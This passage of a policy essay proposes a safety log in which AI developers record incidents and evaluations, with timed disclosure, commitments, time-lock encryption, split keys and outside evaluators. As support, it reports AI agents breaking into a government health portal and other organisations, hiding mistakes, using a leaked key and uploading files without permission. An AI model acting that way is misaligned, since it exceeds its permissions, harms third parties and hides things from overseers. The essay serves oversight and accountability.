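Kind          An agent entered another organisation's system without permission
Happened      3 June 2026
Discovered    20 July 2026
Logged        21 July 2026
Affected      One government agency, which has confirmed that it received our report
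Full record   [commitment]
Reason        The agency has not yet fixed the flaw
Details due   30 days after the fix, and no later than 19 October 2026
```

The last line needs a date as well as an event, because the agency might never fix the flaw. The commitment stops Larkfield from rewriting the record while readers wait, but it can cover only what exists on 21 July, such as the agent's transcripts. Larkfield would have to log the conclusions of its investigation in a later entry.

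Certificate logs have a delay too, usually at most a day, but it is the same for every certificate and no CA can ask for a longer one. In a safety log the delay would last weeks or months, and somebody would have to decide its length for each entry.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, has worked to a similar timetable for years. It reports each flaw privately to the vendor, the company or project that has to fix it. Google Project Zero (2019) sets out the terms on a page that the team last revised in July 2025:

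- The vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it does so, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later.
- If the vendor promises a fix within 14 days after the deadline, the team may wait for it.
- Otherwise the team publishes the details on day 90, even though the flaw is still open.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days.

In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would add a short early notice, published within about a week of reporting a flaw, that gives the vendor's name, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis wanted to help companies that build on other companies' products. For example, a phone maker that learns of a flaw in a chip's software can prepare to pass on the fix. He argued that the notice would not help attackers, since it contains no technical details and everyone knows that complex software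 has flaws. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings. One drawback is that the notice doesn't show how serious the flaw is.

The trial is still running. On 3 November 2026, the public table in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 flaws within their deadlines and six that were overdue. Five of the six were in Google's Android system and Pixel phones, and the two oldest were more than four months late. The early notices made it easier for outsiders to see that Google was missing the deadline it sets for others.

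The deadlines seem to have made vendors faster. For over a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers had let vendors choose when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the deadlines. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But these figures come from the team that wrote the policy, and there is no comparison group. The team also understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

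Google argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm because each report usually covers only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find a flaw independently. This argument is weaker now. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security expert, thinks AI has undone the assumptions behind the 90-day window. Carlini and colleagues' account of untrained engineers getting a complete attack overnight supports his view. Faster attackers make it riskier to keep a flaw secret for long, because somebody else may find it, but also riskier to publish it before it is fixed. A safety log could copy the structure of Project Zero's rule, but Google's use of 90 days isn't a good enough reason to choose the same period.

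### Who can grant a delay

Project Zero can hold most vendors to a deadline because it does not have to fix their products. Larkfield would be reporting on itself, so a deadline would do little to constrain it if Larkfield could also move the date.

US securities rules take that power away from the company. A listed company that suffers a cyberattack must tell investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to them. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the filing need not say whether the company has repaired the damage, the incident is continuing or any data was compromised. The company can therefore file before it finishes its investigation.

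Only the Attorney General or a designated official can approve a delay, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Guidelines*. Under the terms of December 2023, the limits were:

| Delay | Required finding |
|---|---|
| First 30 days | Disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety |
| Another 30 days | The same |
| Another 60 days | The risk to national security continues; public safety is no longer enough |
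| Beyond 120 days | An order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator |

The official might also fail to answer a request for delay in time. In that case, the company must still file within the four days, according to an SEC staff answer that PwC reproduces.

These rules would suit a safety log well, with one exception. The four days begin when the company decides the incident is material, so a slow decision delays disclosure. Larkfield's deadline should run from the day it discovers the incident.

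### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives most of the dates, from emails and texts the government released in parliament. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) covers the public announcement.

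| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| 24 September | Australia announces the breach | 14 |

No logging rule would have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI did not know about the breach. It found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review billions of training and evaluation runs.

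The next 29 days are different, because on 12 August OpenAI could have logged that one of its agents had entered a government system in June, whether it had told the government concerned, and when it would publish more. It would have been hard to leave an entry marked "not yet told" unchanged for a month. But OpenAI could not safely have named the portal, which was a single website with a flaw that anyone could use without a password. Project Zero can name Android because an attacker still has millions of lines of code to search. A public entry would also have been a poor substitute for telling Services Australia directly, since only the agency could fix the flaw.

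Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed report. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, telling a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future.

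The government was mostly responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day. They saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email. Larkfield's entry therefore records that the agency has confirmed receipt, not just that Larkfield sent a message.

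The released messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. An agency in that position has its own reasons to delay publishing the details, so it should have a say in the timing but not make the final decision.

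### Other incidents, and OpenAI's new deadlines

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest breach. A reader cannot tell from these dates how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

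Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the discovery dates OpenAI gave for several incidents it published on 16 September, in which models hid mistakes, used a leaked access key or uploaded files without permission. By then, OpenAI had known of one incident for 38 days (since 9 August), one for 69 days (since 9 July) and others for 114 days (since 25 May). OpenAI set itself deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, also published on 16 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "often waited until we could collate several instances into one report".

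Under the framework that Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, OpenAI will publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, go on a slower track. OpenAI set no fixed timetable for these, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before the investigation ends, but does not have to.

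This is an improvement on 114 days, but it sets no deadline for the worst incidents. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach, which also involved another organisation, probably would have too. The complexity of a case is a good reason to delay the details, but not the short notice.

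OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Since a short entry takes minutes to write, a log's rules could require one even in doubtful cases like this, although many trivial entries would make the serious ones harder to find.

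Another problem with a deadline that runs from discovery is that it never starts if the developer doesn't look for incidents. One remedy is to log the searches. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. An entry for such a review could give the period covered, the number of runs that staff or software had examined, and the number of incidents found. Readers could then see which months the developer hadn't searched.

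### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

Several laws and codes already set deadlines for reporting to officials:

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | A state office |
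| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Cybersecurity authorities |

The last of these became binding on 11 September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). It covers flaws in digital products that attackers are actively exploiting, not AI incidents as such.

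None of these rules requires the developer to publish its report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The rules also define reportable incidents narrowly. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. It probably would not cover an agent reading unpublished health statistics. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and the Australian government is working towards an AI safety law in 2027.

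The deadlines show that legislators consider it practical to file a first report within days. Larkfield could publish its short entry with little extra work when it sends the official report.

### Which secrets expire

Delay suits a secret only if something will eventually make it safe to publish. Larkfield's reasons for withholding differ a good deal in this respect:

| What Larkfield withholds | When it becomes safe to publish |
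|---|---|
| Details of an unfixed flaw | After the fix, once most users have installed it |
| The name of an unreleased model | At the launch, or when Larkfield cancels the model |
| Wording that defeats the safety filter | After Larkfield has fixed the filter, unless the wording also works on other models |
| Test questions that are harmless in themselves | When evaluators stop using the test |
| A valuable training method | When competitors have it too, which may take years |
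| Advice on growing a dangerous virus | Possibly never |

The last row differs from the first because nobody can update human biology the way a software vendor can update computers to remove a flaw. A vaccine might reduce the danger one day, but Larkfield can't predict when. If it logged "details due in 90 days" for its virus transcripts, it would have to either publish something dangerous or break its promise. It should use a redacted summary for them and admit that the removal may be permanent.

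One record can contain several of these secrets. Larkfield should therefore give each withheld field its own publication date, so that four pages of virology do not delay everything else.

### Repeated extensions

A developer could turn a delay into permanent secrecy by renewing it. Eight extensions of 90 days add up to almost two years, by which time few people will still care about the incident.

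Some extensions are justified. Project Zero lists 10 exceptions among 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws whose details came out after 216 days. Extensions can stay rare when the person who grants them gains nothing from the delay, and a public list lets outsiders check how rare they are.

The rules for a safety log could require a new public entry for every extension, with the reason, the new date and the name of whoever approved it. Like the securities rules, they could allow fewer reasons as time passes and treat an unanswered request as a refusal. After a fixed maximum delay, Larkfield would have to publish the details or ask for a permanent redaction, which someone who had read the text would have to approve.

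### Details that arrive after the decision

Details published on schedule can still come too late to influence a release. Larkfield tested its model on 4 May. If it released the model a week later and published the details 90 days after the test, customers would have been using the model for almost 12 weeks before anyone outside Larkfield could examine the evidence. Critics could still hold Larkfield to account for the release at that point.

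The threshold, result and decision therefore should not be delayed. They have to stay visible in a redacted summary anyway, and Larkfield should log them before the release. The transcripts are harder to handle because some may never be safe to publish. An outside reviewer could read them before the release and publish an opinion.

Larkfield could also promise not to release the model until it has published certain details. Delaying disclosure would then delay its own product, so it would have a reason to publish quickly. This works for a planned release but not for an incident, which has already happened by the time the developer learns of it.

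### Encryption that unlocks at a set time

Time-lock encryption would prevent Larkfield from withholding the details later. Larkfield would publish the full record in encrypted form on the first day, and readers could decrypt it after a set time, even if the company had changed its mind or gone bankrupt.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner described one method in *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996). Larkfield multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. It picks a number a and hides the decryption key behind this value:

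```
a^(2^t) mod n
```

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. A reader finds the value by squaring a, taking the remainder, squaring that, and so on, t times in all. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers working together are no faster than one. Larkfield knows p and q, so it can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), and then calculate the answer almost immediately.

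If the fastest computer can do a million squarings a second, a delay of 90 days requires:

```
t = 1,000,000 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 90 ≈ 7.8 × 10^12
```

Someone with a computer twice as fast would read the record after 45 days. Such estimates can be very inaccurate. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years.

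A newer method controls the opening date more precisely. Several organisations jointly run a network of servers, such as drand, that publishes a new signed value at regular intervals. Larkfield can encrypt its record so that the value due on 19 October unlocks it. Readers do not need to solve a puzzle, but they must trust that the network will still exist on that day and that not enough of its operators will collude to open the record early.

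Neither method allows for a change of plan. If the agency had still not fixed its website by 19 October, Larkfield could not withdraw the record, because anyone may copy a public log. The network's operators could not make an exception for Larkfield, because the same value opens every file locked to that moment and they would have to withhold it from everybody.

Larkfield could also lock up a page of nonsense, as with Langley's encrypted domain names, and nobody would know until October. Readers would then have proof that it had cheated, but still not the real record.

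Time-lock encryption is therefore safe only for material that will be harmless on the chosen date whatever happens in the meantime. This might include the reasons for a release decision, or the link between a code name and a product that Larkfield has already scheduled for launch. Somebody has to be able to postpone publishing the details of an unfixed flaw, and Larkfield should not set a publication date for the virus transcripts.

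## Who can open a withheld entry

In all three schemes, Larkfield keeps the full record and the salts. Someone outside the company could use a commitment to detect that Larkfield had altered a record, but only if they can get the record and compare it. If Larkfield controls this access, it also decides whether anyone checks its log. The certificate debate stalled over the same problem, because a domain owner who saw ?.example.com had to ask the CA for the hidden name and nobody could guarantee an answer.

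### When the developer can't or won't help

Most of the failures that Sleevi described for CAs could also happen at Larkfield.

Larkfield might refuse to open the entry. A CA that refused an owner's request risked losing the trust of browser makers, and therefore most of its business. Larkfield would risk bad publicity, but it would face legal trouble only if somebody has the power to demand the record.

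Larkfield might also have lost the record or the salt. When a CA loses a certificate, a copy usually survives on the web server that uses it. Nobody but Larkfield needs a copy of the virus transcripts, so there may be no other copy.

Another company might buy Larkfield, or Larkfield might go bankrupt and leave a liquidator with no reason to pay to store old transcripts. A CA's closure does limited damage because new public certificates last at most 200 days, but a buyer could run Larkfield 3 for years. The log's rules should therefore require whoever takes over a model to keep its records, and Larkfield should pay in advance for a copy stored elsewhere.

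Finally, an impostor might ask for the record. CAs struggled to rule this out because any of millions of domain owners could have a right to an answer, and the CA didn't know most of them. A safety log would have only a few authorised readers, so it could list their public keys in advance, and Larkfield could ignore any request without a valid signature. This would stop someone who forged an email, but not someone who stole a key. Urgent requests would be the weak point. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' data to hackers who forged emergency requests from the police. A successful impostor at a CA would learn some server names, whereas one at Larkfield could obtain expert advice on growing a virus. Even genuine readers should therefore see the dangerous fields only on a machine from which they can't copy anything.

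### Who has the power to demand a record

Regulators have the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets, so the Office could announce that Larkfield had broken the rules but probably couldn't publish the evidence in full.

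In the United States, a state attorney general can demand documents from a company suspected of breaking the law. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a small sum for a frontier developer. The larger threat is a lawsuit, in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

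A court can force a company to produce its records, but it may let only lawyers and experts read the sensitive ones, and the case may take years. Under US federal rules, a judge who finds that a company let electronic records disappear to keep them from its opponent can also tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company.

Illinois's annual audits, once they begin in 2028, could reach Larkfield's virus test months after the release that the test was supposed to justify.

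The White House accord of September 2026 adds little to these powers. A CNBC report, carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), says the accord is voluntary and the president encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI has said its new outside assessors support its commitments under the accord. The accord's auditor may therefore be the same organisation as the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer.

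### Embedded evaluators since September

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six team members have company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined kinds of redaction, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

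Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This is the subject on which the public can see the least evidence and most depends on an outside reviewer, yet SecureBio can't publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

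OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

- Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, along with selected evaluations, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases.
- They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
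- OpenAI approves each member of the team.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

Transluce says that this is not employee-like access. The committee is a useful reader because it will see what OpenAI removes. But it belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the parent is overseeing the company too little. A body may also not use its right to look. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not when thezvi wrote about it.

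Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a restriction on how they can use interviews. They may publish something an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they can report that it declined. Mowshowitz was glad of the agreements but thought they fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

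Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This matters for a safety log because even the full record may omit a failed test, and an evaluator who reads only the record won't know to ask about it.

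Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Evaluators' funding varies as much as their access. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate that developer. The argument is sound because Accenture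 could lose far more than one contract by publishing an unwelcome finding.

| Who | What they can demand | What they may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to the model | Its conclusions, but not trade secrets | The public |
| State attorney general | Records relevant to a suspected violation | What it files in court, unless a judge seals it | The public |
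| Court | Records relevant to a case | Its judgment and any unsealed evidence | The public and the parties |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | What the annual audit requires | A report that the developer may redact | The developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Findings without a veto, after narrow redactions | METR's donors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on the rest | Findings on released models, after redactions | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI |

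The evaluators can see a record before anyone suspects a violation, but only with the developer's permission. Regulators and courts don't need that permission, but they usually get involved after something has gone wrong. Larkfield's log would need both groups, and they could read only the records that still exist.

### Keeping the record outside the company

The simplest safeguard is to have an independent custodian hold a copy, an arrangement called escrow. It would work like this:

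1. Larkfield sends the custodian the full record m and the salt r.
2. The custodian computes H(r || m) and checks that it equals the commitment C in the log.
3. The custodian signs a receipt, which Larkfield adds to the log.
4. When an authorised reader asks for the record, the custodian releases it without needing Larkfield's consent.

The record then survives a refusal by Larkfield, a lost salt or a bankruptcy. But the custodian can read everything, may have weaker security than the developer, and may also refuse access or shut down.

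Larkfield could instead encrypt the record and salt with a regulator's public key, so that whoever stores the file can't read it. The regulator should decrypt each file when it arrives and check it against C, because otherwise Larkfield could submit nonsense. The encrypted file should also stay out of the public log, which needs only its hash. Readers keep copies of a log forever, and if somebody stole the regulator's key ten years later, every copy of the virus transcripts would become readable. The regulator would still be a single point of failure, because it could lose the key or a new government could tell it not to look at the files.

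### Splitting the key among five holders

Splitting the key avoids depending on one holder. Larkfield encrypts the record with a random key and divides the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through two points.

Here is an example with small numbers, in which all arithmetic is mod 101. Suppose the key is 42. Larkfield picks two more numbers at random, here 17 and 8, and forms:

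```
f(x) = 42 + 17x + 8x²   (mod 101)

f(1) = 67    f(2) = 7    f(3) = 64    f(4) = 36    f(5) = 24
```

Each holder receives one of these five values, and Larkfield deletes the formula. The key is f(0). If the first three holders cooperate, they can calculate it:

```
f(0) = 3 × 67 − 3 × 7 + 64 = 244 = 42   (mod 101)
```

Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one curve fits both their shares. A real key would have at least 128 bits.

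Suppose the holders are the EU's AI Office, a state attorney general, a government AI security institute, a nonprofit evaluator and an Illinois auditor. The evaluator and the auditor might refuse to help open an entry because they want Larkfield to invite them back. The other three can still open it, but if the attorney general also refuses, perhaps after an election, the entry stays closed. A thief who steals the evaluator's and the auditor's shares still can't read the record, but could with a third share. Larkfield doesn't need a share because it already has the record and could only use the share to refuse.

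The choice of three out of five is a compromise between refusals and thefts. Assume that each holder has a 10% chance of refusing or having lost what it holds, and a 5% chance of having it stolen, independently of the others. Assume also that the thief already has the encrypted file:

| How the outside copy is kept | Chance that nobody can open it | Chance that a thief can read it |
|---|---|---|
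| One full copy | 10% | 5% |
| Five full copies | 0.001% | 23% |
| Split key, any two of five | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| Split key, any three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Split key, all five | 41% | 0.00003% |

A three-of-five split does better than a single copy on both counts. The real risks would be higher than these figures, because the holders are not independent. One flaw in software that all five use could expose every share, and two American agencies might give in to the same political pressure.

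Larkfield also prepares the shares and could hand out wrong ones, so the holders should test them by opening a few entries at random. Each entry needs its own key, or opening one would unlock all the others. The holders should combine their shares on an isolated machine, since whoever controls that machine gets the key.

Larkfield could use this procedure only for the dangerous fields, because it has committed to each field separately. A custodian could hold an ordinary copy of the decision memo while the five holders guard the virus transcripts.

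### Readers who can't repeat what they read

Even if someone can open a withheld entry, confidentiality may prevent them from telling the public anything useful. METR faced this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the new embedded work. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

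In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't tell which one applied to which passage.

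A reader bound by confidentiality can at least publish a verdict on whether the record agrees with the public entry. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something close to this, with evaluators who verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. For Larkfield's virus test, the verdict might be:

```
Entry             41
Material read     Full record, including questions and transcripts
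Matches the log   Yes
Public summary    Consistent
Removals          Justified, except for one page of methods
Could not check   Whether other versions of the model took the test
```

This reveals nothing about viruses. If the log's rules also set a deadline for the verdict, outsiders will notice when a reader misses it.

However, "consistent" can overstate how closely a public version matches the private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

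The public sentence therefore agreed with the private estimate, and a reader limited to "consistent" or "not consistent" would probably have passed it. METR, which was not limited to those verdicts, wrote that "roughly two" would have been more informative and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A log should offer at least a third verdict, "consistent but misleading", and let the reader explain it.

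The public still has to trust whoever gave the verdict. A second reader whom Larkfield had not chosen could examine some of the same records, and a disagreement between the two readers would be informative even if neither could publish the evidence.

The other objection is that every extra copy of a dangerous text is another chance for it to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents show that attackers consider an evaluator worth targeting. The risk is much smaller if evaluators read the records on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on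 other projects can't see that team's material.

Reading on the premises creates no extra copy, so it doesn't help if Larkfield refuses entry or loses the file. Larkfield could use on-site reading for routine checks and keep the split key for emergencies. For the most dangerous pages, such as a complete recipe for a virus, even a 0.1% chance of theft may be too high. Larkfield could leave those pages out of escrow and have an outside reader inspect them before the release, though nobody may be able to check them again.

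### When an entry stays closed

Chrome rejects a certificate within milliseconds if it arrives without valid SCTs. This happens whether the CA was dishonest or careless, and neither the CA nor the website can negotiate an exception. Nothing comparable would happen to Larkfield 3 if entry 41 turned out to be unreadable. People would have to decide what to do, under pressure from a company that wants to keep its customers, so the log's rules should set the consequences in advance.

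An evaluation that can't be proven should be treated as if it had never taken place. If Larkfield can't prove its score of 57%, it should apply the safeguards it promised at 60% until the model has passed a new test whose record outsiders can open. This is a tolerable burden for a company that lost its files in a fire, and it removes the benefit of losing them on purpose. A court or regulator that is able to investigate the motive can decide on punishment later.

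Nobody can repeat an incident to recreate its record. If Larkfield can't open the record of an agent's break-in, the log should list the break-in in the most serious category that the visible facts allow. Otherwise, Larkfield would have an incentive to lose the records of its worst incidents.

Switching the model off immediately could hurt customers who did nothing wrong, as the Chase Bank warnings inconvenienced the bank's. Chrome's deadline for Symantec spared certificates already in use. Larkfield's log could likewise block the company's next release but let the current model keep running under stricter safeguards.

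Someone would still have to enforce the block. The AI Office can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but only after a formal procedure. Elsewhere, enforcement would depend mostly on contracts. Large customers could refuse to buy a model with an overdue entry, and cloud companies that run models for others could have their software compare the hash of a model's files with the log before starting the model. This check would be almost as automatic as a browser's, but it wouldn't work for a developer that runs its models on its own computers.
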